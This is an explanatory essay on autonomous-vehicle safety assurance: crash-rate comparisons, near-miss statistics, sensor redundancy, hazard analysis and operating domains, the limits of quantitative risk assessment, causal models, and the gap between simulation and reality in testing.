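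San Francisco is also where the two studies' baselines disagree. IIHS puts the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, using an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Applying that correction to the IIHS rates makes them nearly match Waymo's in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it raises the rate only to 1.87. Against that baseline, Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city would be about 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting probably gives a fairer comparison, since its cars were not driving in Oakland during the IIHS study. Still, the choice of streets changes the result far more than the confidence interval suggests.

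The correction for unreported crashes has less effect. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Dividing the number of human *crashes* by miles and comparing the result with a fleet's count of crashed *vehicles* is a more damaging mistake. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the mistake nearly halves the human rate.

The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries.

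The comparison does not cover freeways or snow, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse and its current cities get no appreciable snow. A human baseline is ready for freeways, at least, since *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives separate benchmark rates for them.

The formulas also assume that the outcome of one kilometre is independent of the outcome of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and treat as unknown both the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails given that the previous one did. In driverless fleets, an obvious source of correlation is that every car runs much the same software. A bad map update could cause ten crashes in one morning, and a Poisson interval would treat them as ten independent events. A million failure-free kilometres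 on one familiar route are also weaker evidence than a million spread across a city.

### Learning from near misses

Waiting for rare crashes is slow and endangers the people involved. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce the mileage required, including extreme value theory and redundant design.

*Extreme value theory* is the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a dataset. Hydrologists use it to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, the measurement is often *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the method. Analysts select the near misses and reverse the sign of the time to collision, so that larger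 values are more dangerous and zero means a crash. They fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the values beyond a threshold, and extend it to zero to find the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. Multiplying by the number of near misses per hour gives a crash rate.

If *u* is the distance from the threshold to a crash, the fitted chance that an encounter past the threshold ends in a crash is (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), where *σ* sets the spread of the curve and *ξ* the shape of its tail. For 1,000 encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare and a spread of 0.3 seconds, a shape of 0.1 predicts 17 crashes. A shape of zero, where the formula becomes e^(−*u*/*σ*), predicts about seven, and −0.1 predicts one. At −0.2 the curve ends exactly at the point of collision, so the formula predicts that crashes never happen. A moderate number of near misses may be too few to tell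 these shapes apart.

Researchers have tried the method on data from driverless cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work that used the cars' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo sensor data and tested its model against near misses that had not been used to fit it. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Overpredicting severe near misses is safer than underpredicting them, but these are the events from which analysts have to extrapolate to crashes.

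Near misses also have to come from the same process as crashes. A car that brakes late will have a range of close calls before it collides with something, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may go from an ordinary drive to a fatal crash with nothing in between. Nor would a series of shrinking times to collision have preceded the loss of the wheel that came off.

### Redundant sensors and the factor of 100

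A redundant design takes less data to test because companies can test its components rather than the whole car. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They call it the "Approval Trap" when a company instead builds the car first and then tries to prove its failure rate by driving.

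Their example has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Starting from the assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, the estimated chance of a miss is one more than the number of misses, divided by two more than the number of trials. That gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

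*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, whereas 1,000 are enough here. Werling and colleagues warn that they gave up some realism, particularly in the numbers, to keep their examples clear, so the factor of 100 illustrates the principle and is not a reduction that BMW measured.

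The formula also depends on the three sensors failing independently, an assumption made "in this first analysis" because they work on different physical principles. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray hides a pedestrian from two sensors at once. Each sensor's failure rate would hardly change, but the car would miss pedestrians about ten times as often as the formula predicts. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 test encounters would include no such case. Watchkeeper's two-sided flight computer had a similar flaw.

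Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that multiplying the small failure rates of redundant software requires independence, and that establishing independence at very low rates takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. Engineers can sometimes do better by looking for shared causes of failure, such as spray, dirt, a common power supply or similar training data, and testing the sensors together under those conditions. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. Shared causes are easier to find when the operating environment is restricted, as when BMW limited its system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

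## The modelled environment: hazard analysis and operating limits

Before release, designers have to argue mainly from models, and the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the logic of such arguments in the 1990s. A *requirement*, R, describes what people want to be true in the world, for example that the car stops before it reaches anyone on a crossing. A *specification*, S, describes what the machine does with the signals it receives and the controls it operates. The *world assumptions*, W, describe how everything else behaves. The designers have to show that W and S together entail R:

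W, S ⊢ R

S is not enough by itself, because R concerns people and tarmac while S concerns only signals and brakes.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Under S, the car brakes as hard as the tyres allow within half a second of a sensor report that someone is on the crossing. Under W, the sensors report anyone on the crossing from at least 25 metres away, and the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, *μ*, is at least 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt. With speed *v*, delay *t* and gravity *g*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), which is at most 6.7 + 13.1 = 19.8 metres. The car therefore stops at least five metres short of the person, so R follows.

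| Friction | Stopping distance from 30 mph | What happens at 25 metres | Highest speed that allows a stop in 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry) | 19.8 m | The car has stopped | 34 mph |
| 0.4 (slippery) | 29.6 m | It hits the person at 13 mph | 27 mph |
| 0.1 (ice) | 98.4 m | It hits the person at 27 mph | 14 mph |

The software is the same in every row. A mathematical proof that it meets S would still be correct on ice, but it would not establish R, because W is false there. The designers can change S so that the car estimates the friction and slows down, or they can keep the car off icy roads. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a similar requirement for following another vehicle at a safe distance. They want engineers to validate the assumed friction and braking performance and record both in the assurance case.

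### Writing down where the car may drive

Much of W is recorded in the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying an ODD, divides operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Designers then state which values they permit. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, explains that the categories come from an earlier BSI document, PAS 1883, and that the industry still lacked an ODD format for use in simulation. ASAM's proposed format is machine-readable, and its entries must be measurable and verifiable.

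Designers must choose how to describe even a simple condition such as rain. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, distinguishes physical descriptions of weather, such as droplet size, from descriptions of its effects, such as visibility. Droplet size better indicates the conditions the sensors will face, but visibility is easier to understand and more likely to appear in a forecast. Similarly, designers can specify that cycling is not permitted on a road or that no cyclists are present. Connected Places Catapult warns that neither reliably follows from the other, so a specification may need both.

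An ODD can describe a type of road without naming a specific road. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that the target operational domain should name the specific route or area. Parts of the safety case, such as a review of dangerous stretches of road, only make sense for a particular place.

York's SACE guidance uses a more general term, the *operational domain model* (ODM), which also covers robots and medical devices. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of an ODM that is too coarse. An office robot's model might list walls and doors but not what they are made of, although its laser scanner may not detect glass. A shuttle bus's model might list people without separating children from adults. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable, since ten attributes with five values each give nearly ten million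 combinations.

Some operating limits are set by policy rather than by what the machine can physically do. In an example from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a robot can navigate a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, none of the guarantees that depend on its operating domain hold.

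Experts usually write the ODD by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it entirely from data instead. This could reveal limits that the experts missed, but it cannot show that a condition matters if nobody recorded it. General AI models that handle both text and images usually have no ODD to derive. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that their risks are hard to evaluate without one, because they have too many possible applications, and proposes a new set of categories for describing where people use them.

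### From hazards to causes

Once designers have described where the system will operate, they look for hazards. SACE concentrates on the system's decisions. Analysts break a scenario into steps, find each point where the system has to choose, and list its options. They then compare the real state of the world with what the system believes. In one of the SACE examples, a car is about to enter a roundabout where there may be a cyclist. Filling in every combination gives this table:

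| Cyclist present? | Car believes a cyclist is present? | Car enters | Car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Safe |
| Yes | No | Collision | Safe for the cyclist, but for the wrong reason |
| No | Yes | Safe | A car behind may run into it |
| No | No | Safe | A car behind may run into it |

The top row includes a collision that better sensors would not prevent. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical equivalent, an insulin pump that correctly detects a patient's rising blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged. For this reason, they treat the system's belief as a possible cause and leave it out of the definition of the hazardous scenario. They also consider how the surroundings affect severity. A robot that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the robot hit either of them faster.

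Engineers have traditionally traced causes with *fault trees*, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. But some accidents happen when every component does what its specification requires. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. It was lost in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines.

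Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find problems of this kind. Analysts draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, if it came when it should not, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stopped too soon or lasted too long. For the car's brake command at a crossing, the answers might include these:

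- **Missing:** a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is too close.
- **Unwanted:** the car brakes hard for a shadow, and the car behind hits it.
- **Too late:** the software waits for several camera frames before it accepts that somebody is there.
- **Stopped too soon:** the pedestrian passes behind a lamp post, the detector loses her and the car releases the brakes.

The first question would have made analysts of Watchkeeper's take-off command consider the possibility that Side B never received it. Leveson's method, STPA, still depends on the diagram, because analysts won't ask about a command that the diagram omits. It was also not designed to look inside a pedestrian detector, so *AV-SLAF* combines it with cause trees and models of the car's internal algorithms to find the detector's weaknesses and the triggering conditions that expose them.

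### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, sorts scenarios into four groups by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the pedestrian crossing, the groups might contain the following.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses at walking pace in daylight. | Low sun behind a pedestrian blinds the camera. |
| **Unknown** | The shadow of a hot-air balloon crosses the road and the car ignores it. | A child wears a costume that the detector does not recognise as a person. |

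Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They deal with a known hazard, such as low sun, by improving the sensors or restricting when the car drives. They search for unknown hazards, such as a costume that causes the detector to fail, through analysis, simulation and driving. Finding the costume makes it a known hazard, but the car is no safer until somebody fixes the detector or restricts the car's use.

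SACE also considers the boundary of the operational domain model. Scenarios outside the boundary need not be part of the argument for normal operation, whether or not anyone has identified them. Inside it, Hawkins and colleagues want as few unidentified scenarios as possible, and suggest checking the list of identified scenarios against data from systems already in use. Moving the boundary inwards removes both known and unknown hazards, so restricting a system is a powerful way to make it safer. This works only if runtime monitors can detect when the system is about to cross the boundary.

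The boundary can also shrink while the system is running, to what SACE calls a *reduced operating domain*. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed, using its short-range ones, until its passengers can get out safely. Hawkins and colleagues describe three strategies for a self-driving car that meets emergency roadworks. The car can slow down and keep driving itself, keep its speed but only hold its lane while a human does the rest, or slow down and only hold its lane.

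Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to other guidance. Hawkins and colleagues report that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in the UK, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Another proposal is to set a standard for each scenario, so that a car could not make up for being worse around cyclists by being better on empty roads.

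Numerical criteria are easy to misapply. Suppose the target for the whole car is 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, and analysts identify 40 hazards, each with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each rate is below the target, but they add up to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, four times the permitted rate.

### Assumptions, framing and uncertainty

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) collects the flaws that undermine *quantitative risk assessment*, in which analysts model how an accident could happen, assign a probability to each event and calculate the overall risk. Its examples help explain three kinds of gap between the modelled and the deployed environment.

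An *assumptions* gap arises when the model includes a false statement about the world. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant prepared it for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling had suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and the wave that caused the 2011 accident was 14 metres high. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the plant could flood even if it met its specification.

Engineers often rely on assumptions they think are cautious, but Rae and colleagues cite fire safety research in which such assumptions turned out to be the opposite. The same can happen in the braking example. Suppose one car follows another at 30 mph and starts braking half a second after the leader. If the analyst assumes a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 for both cars, they need the same distance to stop once they brake, so a gap of 6.7 metres is enough. But if the leader has better tyres or a drier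 patch of road and gets 0.7, it stops in about 10 metres less, and the follower needs a gap of 16.5 metres.

A model has a *framing* gap when it leaves out something important, even though every statement in it may be true. In the experience of Rae and colleagues, assessments often omit whole categories such as software, human error or maintenance. Assessors may then estimate the risk from broken parts fairly but report it as the total risk. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy that compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with later accidents and incidents there. The analysts had missed a significant share of the hazards and had done worst on problems of management and design.

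Leaving something out of a risk assessment can still be reasonable. George Apostolakis, a defender of quantitative risk assessment, approves of omitting software because nobody has a valid model of how often it fails. Rae and colleagues accept this if the report states the omission clearly, so that the reader knows another method has to cover the software.

An *uncertainty* gap appears when analysts are surer of the result than the model justifies. The most extreme estimate Rae and colleagues had encountered was a 10⁻⁷² probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that number, since (10⁻⁶)¹² = 10⁻⁷².

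Suppose there is a 1% chance that the bolts share a weakness, such as a bad batch of steel, and that in that case all twelve fail together one time in a million. The overall probability rises to about 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸. That is 64 orders of magnitude higher than the original figure, which contributes practically nothing to the new total. At very low probabilities, the chance that the model is wrong usually matters more than the probability it calculates.

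Communication can make this worse. Rae and colleagues describe an analyst who reports that the risk is 10⁻⁸ per year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct, but the audience may remember only the number.

### How far to trust the numbers

Rae and colleagues arrange the flaws on a five-level scale. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of the flaws in all the levels below.

| Level | What it means | Examples of flaws at this level |
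|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts reached the result | No description of the system's boundary or the methods |
| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis greatly outweigh the uncertainty it was meant to measure | No human error; an outdated description of the system |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The errors distort the result but probably do not dominate it | False independence; no plan for keeping the assessment up to date |
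| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree | Disputed data; gaps in scientific knowledge |
| Ω. Ideal | No criticism could change the result | None (nobody can reach this level) |

The researchers checked the list against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects including the Space Shuttle, nuclear reactors and gluten in food. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, so most of them are mistakes that people make in practice. The check is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers added any missing errors they found. They call the order of the levels a hypothesis. It is plausible, at least at the bottom, because a reviewer without a description of the system cannot tell whether the analysts misunderstood it.

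The evidence on accuracy is mostly indirect. A nuclear plant with a predicted rate of one accident in a million years will probably run for 40 years without one, but by the rule of three, that record would rule out only rates above about one in 13 years. Researchers have therefore tested whether different teams get the same answer, because if they don't, most of them must be wrong.

Rae and colleagues review three European exercises in which several teams assessed the same chemical installations. The teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release, but their answers often differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by as many as six. At six orders of magnitude, one team could expect the accident once in 100 years and another once in 100 million. For comparison, in a US study of five nuclear reactors, the estimates for two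 were a factor of ten below the safety target, so an underestimate by more than that factor would have made an unacceptable reactor look acceptable.

The teams could choose their own methods, so the exercises do not show how much their results would have differed with a shared one. The exercises also concerned chemical plants, and the differences may not be the same size for cars. But real companies choose their methods too, and Rae and colleagues found no study that contradicted the exercises. They conclude that quantitative risk assessment, as a general practice, does not have the real-world accuracy claimed for it.

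Rae and colleagues nevertheless defend putting numbers on risks, which they believe "probably helps people design safer systems" if analysts do it well. They draw on Apostolakis, who argued that it helps engineers decide which scenarios to tackle first, combine knowledge from different disciplines, talk to other people affected by the decision and find out where they need more information. For example, an analyst who has to estimate how often a road is icy may discover that nobody knows, and ask for a friction sensor. Rae and colleagues even suggest that several assessments of one system could each contain something useful when their totals are very different.

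They admit that nobody has tested whether this makes systems safer than a cheaper qualitative analysis would. They do not recommend switching to qualitative analysis, however, because it probably has many of the same flaws.

The argument about priorities is the weakest part of the defence. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the ranking of two hazards can easily be wrong too, unless the same error affects both. The defence is stronger on finding a missing sensor or an unexplained dependency, because that does not require accurate totals. In an assurance case, a hazard analysis can therefore support the claim that engineers looked for particular causes and dealt with them. A very small final estimate adds little unless there is separate evidence for the model and its inputs.

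### From lists to causes

An ODD gives limits without the reasons for them. If the entry for the car is "no heavy rain below freezing" and the operator then fits winter tyres, the operator can't tell from the list whether the limit should change. To include the reasons, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), researchers at York, propose models that combine fixed limits, probabilities and causal links in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. The models cover the environment and the inside of the system. Engineers could use them to trace a hazard back to its causes, derive safety requirements from those causes and adjust the limits to the context.

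In AI research, a "world model" usually means a representation that a system learns to predict what will happen next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why such a model is not enough for assurance. It may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how the risk would change if only visibility got worse.

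A *structural causal model* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to possible effects, and rules that determine each variable from its direct causes and chance. To represent an intervention, such as making the road slippery, analysts remove the rule that determines friction and set friction to the chosen value. Judea Pearl writes this as do(*x*). The result of the intervention can differ greatly from what happens on days when the road is slippery without it.

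In this hypothetical example, a fleet drives slowly in winter as a precaution. It makes 1,000 trips, half of them in winter, and the table shows how many trips involve emergency braking.

| | Winter, slow | Summer, fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery road | 16 of 400 trips (4%) | 16 of 100 trips (16%) |
| Good grip | 1 of 100 trips (1%) | 16 of 400 trips (4%) |

Overall, emergencies occur on 6.4% of the slippery trips and 3.4% of the others, so slippery roads appear to nearly double the risk. But most of the slippery trips were in winter, when the cars were slow. To remove the effect of the season, analysts use the adjustment formula

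P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*),

where *y* is an emergency, *x* the state of the road and *z* the season. Since each season accounts for half of the trips, this gives (4% + 16%)/2 = 10% for slippery roads and (1% + 4%)/2 = 2.5% for good grip. A slippery road therefore makes an emergency four times as likely. An engineer who relied on the simple comparison would underestimate the danger of letting the fleet drive faster in winter.

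*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) predates York's proposal and is the most detailed published attempt at such a model for friction. It counts friction of 0.4 or less as reduced, and measures danger by comparing the braking and steering the car needs with what the road allows. Analysts then look for causes they can control, such as rain and temperature, and calculate how much a limit on them would help. The example rule is that the car should not drive when rainfall is at least 10 mm per hour *and* the temperature is 0 °C or below.

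Koopmann and colleagues offer the rule only as an illustration, but it would let the car drive on ice if rain that fell an hour ago had frozen on the road, because no rain is falling now. Their model does not represent time, which they leave to future research.

Even this partial model takes a lot of work. It covers a single car on a bend or at a junction, with no roadworks and no other vehicle that affects its behaviour. Adding traffic would probably create loops, in which two cars each react to the other, and the model would then have to include time. To estimate the effect of friction, analysts need data on nine other variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure, wheel slip and planned steering. With three levels for each variable, there are 19,683 combinations. Observing each combination thirty times on good roads and thirty times on slippery ones would take nearly 1.2 million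 observations. Analysts can reduce that number by assuming a simple mathematical relationship between the variables, but that adds another assumption about the world.

The data must also come from real roads, at least while analysts are still checking the model, because there is no generally accepted test of whether a simulation is realistic enough. Rare weather is a particular problem because, as Koopmann and colleagues point out, drones filming traffic may record very little rain or strong wind.

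Checking the result is also difficult. Koopmann and colleagues compare two small models of heavy rain, one representing reality and the other an expert's description of it. The expert has the causes wrong but predicts the frequency of heavy rain exactly, so comparing frequencies reveals no difference. Measures that also compare how the variables depend on one another detect the mistake, but Koopmann and colleagues advise using them to guide experts rather than to accept or reject a model.

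Causal models may also help with machine-learning components. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) uses one for an industrial fault detection system, to turn engineers' knowledge into requirements for the machine-learning model and its data. For instance, if engineers know that friction depends on tyre temperature, they can require training data from cold tyres.

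Zou and colleagues illustrate their own method with driving examples. These examples can show that engineers are able to build such models, but only a comparison on the same system could show that those engineers miss fewer hazards than teams using STPA and an ordinary ODD.

Causal models are most likely to help with assumptions and uncertainty, because they expose both to criticism. They help less with framing. Koopmann and colleagues explain that the important information in a causal diagram lies in the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect. But the diagram doesn't show whether an arrow is missing because an expert considered the effect and rejected it or because nobody thought of it.

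## Simulators and datasets as substitutes for the deployed environment

Besides hazard analyses and operating limits, which are written for people to read, engineers build versions of the deployed environment that they can test software against. A *simulator* generates situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and calculates what happens when the car reacts, but its model of how the world behaves can be inaccurate. A *dataset* is a sample of recorded situations, usually images labelled with what they show, and it can be unrepresentative.

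### From a scenario to a failure rate

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested one scenario in a simulator and then on a test track. A car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which a quantity can have a range instead of a fixed value. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres and then pauses for 1 to 3 seconds.

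For each test, software picked values at random from these ranges and ran the scenario with Apollo, an open-source driving system. The software scored each run by the shortest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, and counted 2.5 metres or less as unsafe. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe.

That 2% does not estimate how often the car would endanger pedestrians on a road. Most real pedestrians don't hesitate, and those who do have no reason to choose every delay in the range equally often. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that testers need as the *probability of failure per scenario*:

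pfs = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the car fails in scenario *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op(*x*) describes how often *x* occurs in operation. Testers often report instead how many kinds of scenario they have covered, but Zhao and colleagues point out that neither coverage nor the number of faults fixed gives an estimate of the remaining risk. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

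Rare, dangerous scenarios contribute to pfs but seldom turn up in a random sample. Testers can run them more often than they occur and then correct for it, a method known as *importance sampling*. If they pick scenario *x* with probability *q*(*x*), each failure gets the weight Op(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimate from *N* runs is

(1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) Op(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 hesitates, and the car fails in 2% of encounters with pedestrians who hesitate and in one in 100,000 of the others. The true failure rate is then about 3 in 100,000, so 10,000 random encounters would probably include no failures. If testers make half of the 10,000 pedestrians hesitate, they get about 100 failures. The raw failure rate of 1% is more than 300 times too high. But each of these failures has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so together they add 2 in 100,000 to the estimate.

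The other third of the risk comes from ordinary encounters, where oversampling hesitation does not help. In 95% of such test campaigns, none of the 5,000 ordinary encounters ends in failure, and the risk estimate is a third too low. In nearly all the rest, a single ordinary failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about seven times the true risk. Testers therefore need to know roughly which kinds of encounter lead to failures before they choose what to oversample. They also need road data to set the weights, because if one pedestrian in 200 hesitates, the risk from hesitation is five times as large.

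*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of simulations needed by dividing the system into parts. Its example is an emergency braking system that measures distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, a mathematical proof shows that the median is accurate, so the researchers can run their simulations under the other conditions. This gave a stronger result than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. The result is still a probability for the environment described in Scenic.

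### How far the real rate can be from the simulated one

Let *P* be the distribution of outcomes on real trips and *Q* the distribution on simulated ones. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

A failure is one such event, so the real and simulated failure probabilities can differ by as much as this distance, but no more.

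Suppose engineers simulate ten million trips without a failure. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below 3 in 10 million trips. Suppose also that the simulator omits a situation that occurs once in 10,000 real trips and always causes a failure, perhaps a lorry carrying a load of traffic signs. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times the calculated limit. Another hundred million failure-free simulated trips would lower that limit but would not change the real rate.

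Real trips are a much better way to find such an omission. There is a 95% chance that 30,000 trips would include the situation at least once. Human drivers could make those trips, because the engineers only need a recording of the lorry. For much rarer omissions, the number of trips needed becomes impractical again.

The total variation distance is usually impossible to calculate for a realistic simulator, and it can be misleadingly large. If every simulated tree has slightly the wrong leaves, the distance between the simulated and real camera images may be close to 1, even though the car brakes at the same point in both environments. Running the same test in both and comparing what the car does is more useful.

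### The same tests in simulation and in reality

Fremont and colleagues chose seven of their simulated tests and repeated them on a track in California, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They made 23 runs. The intervals below treat the runs as independent, which probably makes them too narrow because the runs repeat only seven tests.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Same result on the track | 95% interval |
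|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 24–91% |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 68–99.8% |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second, so simulation had helped the researchers find a real weakness. But in the one run that was safe only in simulation, the shortest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the track.

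Some of the disagreement came from the track. In five runs of one test, the shortest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because someone started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the actual timings for several runs and used them to simulate those runs again. The paths of the real and simulated cars still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

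Track tests take too much time and labour to repeat often enough to be conclusive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. A second group of unsafe simulations went untested on the track because the equipment made them hard to reproduce.

A later experiment used a small model car indoors, which made it easier to find out why the results differed. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing two driving systems on the same obstacle courses. The tests simulated everything, drove the real car on simulated sensor data, inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data (*mixed reality*), or used only real equipment and obstacles. One driving system steered directly from camera images with a neural network. The other used lidar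 to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. Neither system failed on an easy course. The table shows the failures on the harder ones.

| System and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
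| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, the simulator was too easy for one system and too hard for the other. For the camera system, it was too hard in one room and too easy in the next. Engineers therefore cannot measure a simulator's realism once and rely on that measurement for every test.

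To find the cause of the failures, the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so the failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulated car also turned left much more tightly than the real one, but this did not change the result once the detection errors were gone.

With samples this small, a difference as large as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would arise about 8% of the time even if the lidar system had the same failure rate in both settings. The experiment with true positions makes chance a less likely explanation. A model car in a room also avoids most of the conditions that make a road difficult, so the agreement in mixed reality may not carry over to a full-size car in rain.

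*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and distinguishes *false confidence*, when a simulator misses a real failure, from *false alarms*, when it produces a failure that does not happen in reality. Of these studies, 179 try to make simulation and reality more alike, but only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour. The review warns that more realistic simulated images do not by themselves show that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict.

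Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore searches for failures that occur in several of them. This should remove many false alarms, but it is less useful against false confidence, because simulators whose developers all forgot the same situation will all miss failures in it.

### Making a simulator credible

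Engineers in safety-critical industries have procedures for deciding whether to trust a simulator. They check that the software does what its developers intended, compare its results with reality, and then approve it for a stated use. A simulator with crude graphics may be good enough to test braking distances but useless for testing a pedestrian detector.

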